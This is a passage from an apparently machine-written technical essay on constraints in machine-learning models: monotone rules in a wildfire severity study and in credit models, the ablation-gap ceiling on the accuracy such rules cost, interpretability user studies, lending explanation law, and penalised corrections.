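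An extrinsic symmetry creates no such conflict between labels, and earlier work had found that it can help. It can also do harm by removing an easy clue. In one test, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. An ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time. A network that treated left and right as mirror images succeeded only 71.5% of the time, because it could tell the sides apart only by their shades of grey.

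To calculate the bound, a designer must know how often each input occurs and its correct answer. This is easy for printed digits but rarely possible for a new scientific problem.

### What a reader can check

A reader can test a model's physical structure by rotating a molecule and checking whether the predicted forces rotate with it, or by running a simulation without a thermostat and checking whether the total energy stays constant. For a small Hamiltonian network, a reader can also plot the learned energy against position and momentum. Greydanus and colleagues found that the learned energy closely resembled the true energy apart from a constant, which has no effect on the motion. On the more complicated pendulums, Gruver and colleagues found that the learned energy could diverge from the true energy, so a reader can rely on the plot only after comparing it with a known energy.

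Energy conservation and rotational symmetry do not by themselves make a model's weights readable. According to *UniFFBench* (2025), the UMA models have up to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on half a billion atomic structures. Their predictions respect rotational symmetry, but nobody can follow how the weights produce a particular force.

PET calculates an energy for each atom and adds these up, but training compares only the total energy and the forces with the correct values. The network could move some energy from one atom to its neighbour in every arrangement without changing the total or the forces. A high value for one atom therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the atom is under strain.

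## A wildfire model with required directions of effect

A designer sometimes knows only the direction of an effect. A fire officer, for example, may be sure that hot, dry and windy weather makes fires more severe without having an equation for it. A monotone constraint builds this knowledge into a model by preventing the prediction from falling, or from rising, as a chosen feature increases. A reader then knows which way each constrained feature can move the prediction, though not by how much.

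Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, can obey a required direction of effect exactly. Programs such as XGBoost do this by restricting the splits they consider and limiting the values of the leaves (Koklev, 2025, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*). This stops any tree from predicting less severe fires on the hotter side of a temperature split, so the sum of the trees can't break the rule either. In an example from scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints*, the constrained model follows the general trend but not the local ups and downs.

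Kriuk argues that how much accuracy a model loses under such rules depends mainly on which other features it has and how the researcher tests it. Researchers who impose these rules often find a small loss and conclude that the rule did almost no harm.

### Grading 26,681 fires

Kriuk trained boosted trees to grade 26,681 fire records from Russia, from least to most severe, as controlled burns, uncontrolled burns or wildfires. The features were temperature, humidity, wind, rain, latitude and longitude. Under the textbook rule, predicted severity can't fall as temperature or wind increases, or rise as humidity or rain increases. A "screened" rule instead takes each direction from the average response of an unconstrained model on the training data. Neither rule constrains latitude or longitude. The losses below are for the screened rule unless stated otherwise.

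Wildfires make up 88.6% of the records, so a model that always answers "wildfire" is 88.6% accurate. Kriuk therefore used macro-F1, which gives rare classes equal weight. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's real cases that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. The model that always answers "wildfire" has an F1 of 0.940 on wildfires and zero on the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.313.

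Measured accuracy also depends on how the fires are split between training and test data. In a random split, a test fire may be close to several training fires, so the model can do well by memorising local patterns. Spatial blocking divides the map into squares and keeps all the fires in a square on the same side of the split. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, explain that random splits overstate accuracy when the data are clustered. Blocks can understate it when the model will be used near the training locations. They recommend a split in which test points are about as far from the training points as the places where people will use the model will be.

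### Why the price has a ceiling

Kriuk proves that a monotone constraint on a set of features can't reduce accuracy by more than removing those features would (the ablation gap).

1. Take any model that ignores temperature. Its prediction stays level as temperature rises, so it never falls, and the model obeys the rule. It would also obey the opposite rule.
2. The models that obey the rule therefore include every model that ignores the constrained features.
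3. The best model in a set is at least as good as the best model in any part of that set. So the best constrained model is at least as good as the best model without the constrained features.
4. Subtracting the error of the best unconstrained model from both gives 0 ≤ price ≤ ablation gap.

The proof works for any measure of error, including one based on macro-F1. It also provides a simple check, because a constrained model should never have a higher error than a model without the constrained features.

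A rule can lower accuracy by as much as the full gap. Suppose half of all fires are hot and mild, the other half are cool and severe, and the rule says that heat can't lower severity. Temperature alone would predict the severity of every fire, but a model that obeys the rule can do no better than ignore temperature and get half of them wrong. The drop in accuracy and the gap are then both 0.5. A drop close to the gap is therefore evidence that the rule doesn't fit the data, while a drop far below a large gap is some evidence that it does. If the gap is close to zero, even a false rule can lower accuracy only slightly, so the drop provides no evidence about the rule.

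In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) had already defined the gap as the importance of a group of features, and derived confidence intervals for it and a test of whether it is zero. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) describes a way to run the test by estimating the error with the features and the error without them on separate halves of the data. The theory assumes independent cases, so it would need adapting for fires that share weather with their neighbours.

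### How free coordinates hide the price

The table gives Kriuk's macro-F1 scores.

| Model | Random split | 2-degree blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 0.7028 | 0.5602 |
| Weather only | 0.7358 | 0.5030 |
| Weather only, constrained | 0.3888 | 0.3713 |
| Weather and coordinates | 0.8316 | 0.6029 |
| Weather and coordinates, weather constrained | 0.7843 | 0.5850 |

In the random split, the constraint lowered the model's score by 0.0473 with coordinates (from 0.8316 to 0.7843) and by 0.3470 without them (from 0.7358 to 0.3888), a drop about seven times as large. The constrained weather-only model did little better than one that always predicts "wildfire", and it never correctly identified a controlled burn.

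Kriuk calls this effect shielding. Location predicts the type of fire well, so a model that can't use the weather freely can rely on location instead. With coordinates, removing the weather features lowers the score by only 0.1288, which limits how much any rule about weather can lower it. Without coordinates, removing the weather features leaves no features at all and lowers the score by 0.4226, so a rule about weather can lower the score much more.

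The lower ceiling doesn't explain all of the difference. The constraint removed 37% of the weather's value when the model had coordinates and 82% when it didn't. The 82% loss suggests that the rule fits the weather data badly. Kriuk (2025), in *Advancing Eurasia Fire Understanding Through Machine Learning Techniques*, had already found signs of this in the same records. Burns, which have the two lowest grades, tended to occur in windier weather, and natural fires in more humid weather. Both patterns contradict the textbook rule. The screened directions have a different weakness, because they came from a model that had coordinates even when Kriuk applied them to the weather-only model. Directions chosen without coordinates might have reduced performance less.

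Adding a free feature can widen the accuracy gap between a constrained model and an unconstrained one. This happens with the machine that fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, if all four combinations are equally common. A model that uses only the first valve predicts failures no better than chance, so a rule about that valve doesn't reduce its accuracy. A model that uses both valves can predict every failure. Requiring that opening the first valve never makes failure less likely then lowers accuracy by 0.25, because the rule is false whenever the second valve is open. Kriuk's proof that the gap can't grow covers only the case where the designer moves a feature from the constrained group to the free one, keeping the same total list of features.

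### The same rule under stricter tests

Kriuk repeated the experiment with larger and larger squares, always with coordinates available.

| Test | Ablation gap | Measured price |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.1288 | 0.0473 |
| 1-degree blocks | 0.0942 | 0.0456 |
| 2-degree blocks | 0.0427 | 0.0179 |
| 5-degree blocks | 0.0184 | 0.0229 |
| 10-degree blocks | 0.0050 | −0.0139 |

The gap between the model with all the features and the coordinates-only model shrank because what the full model had learned about weather was less useful in distant regions. When the block size increased from 1 degree to 10 degrees, the full model's score fell from 0.6534 to 0.5218, while the coordinates-only model's score fell only from 0.5592 to 0.5168.

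With a gap of 0.0050, even a rule that heat makes fires milder would have seemed to barely worsen predictions, so the last row alone doesn't establish that the actual rule improves them.

In the 5-degree row, the constrained model scored slightly below the model without weather features, although it could have matched that model by not using the weather features. The constraint therefore lowered the score by more than the gap, which the proof rules out for the best possible models but not for trained ones like these.

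### A noise floor from impossible results

Kriuk used results like this to estimate how small a difference the experiment can detect. When one model's hypothesis class contains another's, the model with the larger class should score at least as well. It scored worse in 18 of the 318 such comparisons across all the settings. Kriuk took the largest of these reversals, 0.0220, as the noise floor. It came from adding sunlight to the constrained model as an extra feature with a required direction. The new model could have matched the original score of 0.5850 by giving sunlight no effect, but it scored 0.5630.

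By this standard, the performance drop of 0.0179 under 2-degree blocks is too small to interpret. A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled blocks, gives a 95% interval that extends about 0.025 either side of the drop and so includes zero. The drop of 0.0473 in the random split is more than twice the floor.

The floor is only a rough guide. It is a maximum, so it tends to rise with the number of comparisons, and some of the 318 comparisons are repeats because changing the block size doesn't alter a random split. The performance drop of 0.0229 at 5 degrees is just above the floor, even though it exceeds its own ceiling. Some reversals may also be real benefits, since a smaller model class can perform better by having less estimation error. Kriuk accepts this and expects training with other random seeds to raise the floor.

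To show that a constraint does little harm to performance, a researcher can choose a tolerable loss and check whether the confidence interval stays within it. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) set the limit at 0.01 AUC. In ten comparisons, the largest loss that the intervals allowed was 0.0017. This is good evidence that the constraint lowers AUC only slightly, but only the ablation gap can show whether a false rule would have lowered it just as little.

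### Credit models with the directions reversed

Koklev tested monotone constraints on five credit datasets, requiring, for example, that predicted risk never fall as a borrower's late payments increase. As a check, Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every required direction reversed. The table shows the loss of AUC as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC.

| Dataset | Expected directions | Reversed directions |
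|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 2.3% | about 4% |

On the fifth dataset, German Credit, neither loss was clearly different from zero, probably because the test set had only 300 cases.

Kriuk's proof also applies to reversed rules, because a model that ignores a feature obeys those too. The loss from a reversed rule therefore can't exceed the ablation gap, so the gap on Give Me Some Credit must be at least 21.2%, apart from training error. This means the loss from requiring the expected directions was at most about a hundredth of what the constrained features contributed, which is much stronger evidence for those directions than the 0.2% loss alone.

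The Polish result is less reassuring, because the expected directions worsened performance more than half as much as the reversed ones did. Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 features, and some of those directions may be wrong. The size of the loss there also depends on how error is measured. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, got about 13% worse.

### Why violations don't predict the price

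How often an unconstrained model breaks a rule is not a reliable guide to how much performance it loses when the rule is enforced. Kriuk measured violations by moving each weather feature slightly up and down and checking which way the prediction went, ignoring negligible changes. In the random split, the unconstrained model with coordinates and the unconstrained weather-only model each broke the textbook rule in 48% of checks, about the rate expected by chance. Enforcing the rule reduced performance by 0.0501 for the model with coordinates and by 0.3516 for the weather-only model.

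A violation shows only that the prediction moved the wrong way, and the movement may be too small to change the model's answer. If a feature has no real effect, an unconstrained model can respond to it in any direction, and forbidding one direction does not reduce its accuracy. The direction of a strong effect is easier to learn. In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026), an unconstrained model trained on artificial data learned the right directions until the researchers cut the effects to a quarter of their original strength.

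In a medical example, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients. They constrained the model so that a worse value on any of seven features, including tumour stage and grade, could never lower the predicted risk. The unconstrained model broke this rule in 47.5% of checks overall and 90.2% of those for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease. Yet the constrained model had an AUC of 0.723 and the unconstrained one 0.718, a difference that could easily be chance.

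The patients in this trial with more advanced tumours had fewer recurrences, probably because they had received stronger treatment, as the asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data had. The constrained model couldn't use that pattern, so it almost stopped using stage, grade and carcinoma in situ, and made up the lost accuracy using features without a required direction. This is a practical example of the first step of Kriuk's proof. A doctor who reads that a worse stage "never lowers risk" might assume that it raises risk, when in this model stage has almost no effect.

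### A screening procedure

Kriuk recommends checking whether an experiment can measure a price before training any constrained model. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the features, the ones to constrain, the way of splitting the data and the measure of accuracy. Set a noise floor.
2. Train an unconstrained model on all the features and record its test score.
3. Train the same kind of model, on the same splits, without the features to be constrained. The drop in score is the estimated ablation gap.
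4. If the gap is smaller than the noise floor, stop and report that this test can't measure the price of any rule on those features.
5. Otherwise, train the constrained model. If it scores below the model from step 3 by more than the noise floor, look for a fault in the training.
6. Report the price, the gap, the noise floor and the list of free features.

On the fire data with 10-degree blocks, the gap of 0.0050 is below the floor of 0.0220, so the procedure stops after two models. With 2-degree blocks, the gap of 0.0427 is large enough to pass step 4, but the performance loss from the constraints is 0.0179, which is too small to interpret, so passing that step doesn't guarantee a usable result.

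Setting the noise floor is the hardest part. All of Kriuk's 318 comparisons involve at least one constrained model, so a researcher starting from scratch can't estimate the floor this way before step 4. They could instead repeat steps 2 and 3 with several random seeds and see how much the gap varies, or add a column of random numbers to the unconstrained model's inputs. The model could ignore that column, so any loss of accuracy comes from training.

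### Constraints that the ceiling doesn't cover

The proof depends on its first step, that a model can obey the constraint by ignoring the feature. Kriuk points out that this also holds for rules that limit how fast a prediction may change with a feature, or that allow the prediction only one peak. It also holds for soft constraints of any strength, if the penalty is zero for every model that ignores the feature.

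A differential equation often fails this condition. Suppose a model of an object's height over time must obey the law of free fall, with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, and the object is a soap bubble that hangs still for a second. A model that ignores time predicts the height perfectly, so the ablation gap is zero. But a constant height breaks the law, and even with the best starting height and speed, a curve that obeys it has a typical error of about 37 centimetres. The constraint therefore adds far more error than the gap. Some equations do accept a constant, including the convection equation for dye in a stream. The gap is then an upper limit on the added error, but the comparison model uses neither place nor time, so that limit is the network's whole improvement over a constant prediction. Conservation of water also fails the condition, because a river model that ignores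 rain and predicts a steady flow would create water.

The proof also doesn't cover a cap on the number of features. In the earlier example with 100 equal effects, each feature explains 0.01 of the variance, so removing one adds 0.01 to the error. A limit of five features removes 95 of them and adds 0.95. A model that leaves out one feature can still use the other 99, so it doesn't automatically meet the limit.

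### How reliable the fire figures are

The proof needs no data, but the effect sizes come from one dataset and one random seed. Kriuk is the only author of both the study and the paper that introduced the data. The records cover 13 months, and their grades are ordered types of fire, not measurements of severity. About two-thirds of the 0.0473 drop in performance comes from worse predictions for controlled burns, which make up only 333 of the 26,681 records.

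The labels may also contain errors. Kriuk's earlier paper reports a model that misclassified 59 peat fires, but the class counts in the later study allow at most 27 in the whole dataset. If some fire types are mislabelled, the order of severity could be wrong too, and a correct rule about weather would appear to reduce accuracy. The sevenfold difference shows how much free features can hide in one case, but not how large the effect typically is.

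## What a constraint buys and how to weigh it against the price

A constraint is worth using if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It can improve accuracy when data are scarce or when a misleading pattern in the data stops holding. It can also make a model easier to understand, which helps people catch its mistakes, give reasons for a decision or repair a fault before anyone uses it.

### How well people use a readable model

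Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. The model used either two of these features or all eight, and people saw its predictions with or without its coefficients. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment in the tests, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model rather than from its accuracy.

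The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each apartment, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate on average than the people using it.

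Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who didn't. A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US median had the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

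weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

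The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again made smaller corrections when they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were.

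These results come from members of the public using one type of model for one task, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The researchers themselves got the benefit that the study failed to find among its participants, since they came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the coefficients and asking where the model would go wrong. Caruana and colleagues spotted the asthma pattern in their pneumonia model in much the same way. Readable models may therefore help auditors looking for faults more than users estimating a price.

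Later evidence is only slightly more favourable. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bikes with either a transparent model or a black box. Among those who couldn't change the model's predictions, the average error was 121.6 with the transparent model and 137.0 with the black box. These groups had only 52 and 40 people, and the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, although it went in the same direction in the study's other groups. Letting people adjust the predictions had a clearer effect. The average error was 128.3 for people who couldn't change them and 100.0 for people who could use them freely.

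Explanations of single predictions can make people too trusting. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, without making their final decisions more accurate. Another study in the review, with only 25 participants, gives some support to constraints on the model itself. Participants understood a model's behaviour better when it had no irrelevant features, a simple boundary between its answers, and mistakes that were less random.

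### What the law requires

Some organisations have to give reasons for their decisions whether or not the reasons improve anything. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out any principal reason for the refusal.

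The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a real reason, the lender must give "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. An accurate notice may therefore leave the applicant with little understanding of the model.

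The interpretation does not require an inherently interpretable model or any single method for choosing the reasons. One method it accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. Suppose a refused applicant gets 5 points for card debt, 10 for length of credit history and 20 for income, while those who just passed average 30, 18 and 22. The shortfalls are 25, 8 and 2, so card debt is the main reason.

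This is simple for an additive model because each factor has its own points. But suppose a more complex model deducts 20 points only from people who have both high card debt and a short credit history. The lender could attribute 10 points to each factor, or all 20 to whichever factor it considers second. Any post-hoc explanation involves this choice, so different methods can rank the reasons differently. A lender with an opaque model can still comply if its reasons are accurate, but showing that they are takes more work. If Rudin is right that simple models usually predict about as well on tabular data, the lender can avoid that work by using one and lose little accuracy.

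The CFPB used to give more guidance on AI. In an archived post, *Innovation spotlight*, it wrote that the rules do not allow lenders to use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, it told lenders not to rely on the reasons in its sample checklist if those were not the real reasons. The CFPB withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty to give accurate reasons remains in the official interpretation. It also amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices.

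The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including some used for credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*). A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). The system's instructions for use must describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article doesn't require or prohibit any particular type of model.

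The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to ask for an explanation of some decisions that affect them. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Article 86* also doesn't give people a right to see how the model works. A bank could presumably comply by truthfully explaining that a score from an opaque model counted for half of its decision and that missed payments were the main reason for the low score.

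The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, postponed Article 13 of the Act to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. It is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

### Adding a penalised correction

To lose less accuracy, a designer can keep the constrained model and add an unconstrained one that corrects it, with a penalty that keeps the correction small. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) developed this method for neural networks in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*. They applied it to symmetry, but it also works for other restrictions, such as requiring a model to be linear.

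In their networks, each layer adds the output of a symmetric set of weights to that of an unrestricted set. As *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) sets out, training penalises the two sets by

‖W₁‖² / 2σ₁² + ‖W₂‖² / 2σ₂²,

where W₁ holds the weights of the symmetric part, W₂ holds the unrestricted weights, and σ₂ is much smaller than σ₁. If σ₂ is a tenth of σ₁, an unrestricted weight costs 100 times as much as a symmetric one of the same size. The network therefore uses the unrestricted weights only where they reduce the error substantially.

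*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) uses a simpler version with one correction at the end. The prediction is f_constrained + f_free, and training minimises

mean squared error + β × average of f_free².

If the constrained part misses the right answer by r, the best correction g minimises (r − g)² + βg², which gives g = r/(1 + β). With β = 1 the correction removes half of the miss, and with β = 0.1 it removes about 91%. The sine example had the same shrinkage, where s = 1/(1 + β) multiplied the coefficients for the fine ripple. The best β in that example falls from 1 at 667 samples to 1/3 at 2,000, because more data give a better estimate of the ripple.

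A correction of this kind suits an approximate symmetry, one that holds in the data with small exceptions. The 2026 paper tests it in a simulated world where the rules are almost the same in every direction, but one fixed axis is special. Rotations about that axis leave the rules unchanged, so a test that used only those rotations would not reveal the errors of an exactly symmetric model. A test of whether the full symmetry holds also has to tilt objects away from the axis.

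The correction can also bring back the fragile patterns the constraint was meant to exclude. In the earlier example with one cause and one effect of an outcome, the designer could add a correction based on the effect to the cause-only predictor. The table shows the mean squared error before and after the link between the outcome and its effect reverses.

| Correction | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
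|---|---|---|
| None (cause only) | 1 | 1 |
| Half strength (β = 1) | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| Full strength (β = 0) | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The half-strength correction gets three-quarters of the benefit of using the effect, and about a third of the harm if the link reverses.

With a correction added to the model, a reader can no longer be sure that a prediction obeys the constraint. How much they can still check depends on where the correction enters. If there is a single correction at the end, they can see its size for every case. A bank could show that its readable model put an applicant's risk of default at 12% and the correction raised it to 13%. It could also cap the correction at, say, 3 percentage points. If the bank refuses everyone above 20%, the readable model alone would determine the decision for every applicant it puts below 17% or above 23%. Finzi, Benton and Wilson's networks have a correction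 in every layer, and later layers mix it with the constrained part, so a reader can't separate their contributions as easily.

### Using the constrained model as a check

Another way to avoid the loss of accuracy is to let the unconstrained model make the predictions and use the constrained one to check them. When the two disagree, a person reviews the case.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an unconstrained model gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in 5% of cases and a constrained one in 5.5%. Because they learned from the same data, they share most of their mistakes, and both are wrong in 4% of cases. Only the unconstrained model is wrong in another 1%, and only the constrained model in another 1.5%, so they disagree in 2.5% of cases. A reviewer who resolved every disagreement correctly would reduce the error from 5% to 4%. But the unconstrained model is already right in 60% of the disagreements,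 so a reviewer who is right less often than that would do worse than the unconstrained model alone.

Checking the unconstrained model's answers against the constrained model's can't catch mistakes that both make, and patterns in the training data that cause errors in one will often cause them in the other. Agreement also doesn't show that the unconstrained model reached its answer on a sound basis. A person can still read the constrained model to find patterns in the data, then test whether the unconstrained model has learned them too.

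Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could also warn people about unusual cases. In their fourth experiment the warning helped, but the researchers had picked the apartments and written the warnings themselves. An automatic detector would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones. The researchers also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's coefficients until someone asks to see them.

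Keeping the accurate model and explaining it post hoc is simpler because it needs no second predictor, but it has the weakest guarantee because the explanation may not match what the model does. It can be enough when someone needs to know only a limited fact about the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes methods that use a model's internal activations to predict when it will make a mistake, so that the system can pass the case to another method. Researchers can test these warnings by counting how often they are right, even if nobody understands the model. They cannot test in the same way whether a model is free of unknown faults like the asthma pattern.

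### The break-even chance of a shift

When the main benefit is protection against distribution shift, a short calculation shows how likely the shift has to be. Suppose a constraint lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points in normal use and raises it by 8 points if a shift occurs. If the chance of a shift is p, the expected gain in points is

8p − 0.5(1 − p),

which is above zero when p is greater than 0.5/8.5, or about 6%.

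In this calculation, p is the share of the model's cases that come after the shift. If a shift would come halfway through the model's life on average, it must have about a 12% chance of happening for the constraint to break even. Monitoring lowers p. If a team uses a model for three years and would notice a shift and replace the model within a month, at most about 3% of its cases can come after the shift. The constraint would then not be worth the accuracy it loses, even if a shift were certain, unless the errors in that month did unusual harm.

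Errors often differ in how much harm they do. If an extra error in normal use costs c₁ and an error avoided after the shift would have cost c₂, the break-even chance becomes

0.5c₁ / (0.5c₁ + 8c₂).

Inspection also changes the break-even chance. Suppose reading the constrained model has a chance q of revealing a fault that nobody would have found in the unconstrained one, and fixing that fault raises accuracy in use by v points. The break-even chance is then (0.5 − qv)/8.5. The following table gives invented cases.

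| Situation | Break-even chance of a shift |
|---|---|
| All errors cost the same, and inspection finds nothing | 5.9% |
| Errors after the shift cost ten times as much | 0.6% |
| Errors in normal use cost ten times as much | 38% |
| 5% chance of finding a fault worth 4 points | 3.5% |
| Users overlook more mistakes, at a loss of 0.2 points | 8.2% |

If a fault is worth 4 points, a 12.5% chance of finding it would justify the constraint even without any shift. The last row accounts for the effect that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observed. A designer may be able to avoid that loss by showing the coefficients only to auditors.

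The saving of 8 points is the least certain number in the calculation, because a constraint may protect against one kind of shift and do harm under another. In the tests on tabular data, limiting XGBoost to causal features lowered its accuracy by 7.1 points in new domains, where it was supposed to help. If a designer thinks the constraint is equally likely to save 8 points or lose 7 under a shift, the average saving is only 0.5 points, and the chance of a shift needed to break even rises from 6% to 50%. Testing the constraint on data from several places or periods would therefore be more useful than estimating the chance of a shift more carefully.

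The loss in accuracy is also uncertain. If its 95% interval in normal use runs from 0 to 1.5 points, the break-even chance could be anywhere from zero to about 16%. A drawback measured in other units, such as the hundredfold increase in computation for sparse transformers, first has to be converted into money or lost accuracy.

A penalised correction is a third option between the constrained model and the free one. In the example with one cause and one effect, the half-strength correction has an error 0.125 higher than the full predictor before the reversal and 1.625 lower after it, so it is the better of the two when the chance of a reversal is above about 7%. Removing the correction altogether raises the error by another 0.375 before the reversal and lowers it by another 0.875 after it, which is worthwhile only when that chance is above 30%. Between 7% and 30%, the half-strength correction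 is the best of the three, if the reader can accept a prediction that comes only partly from the cause.
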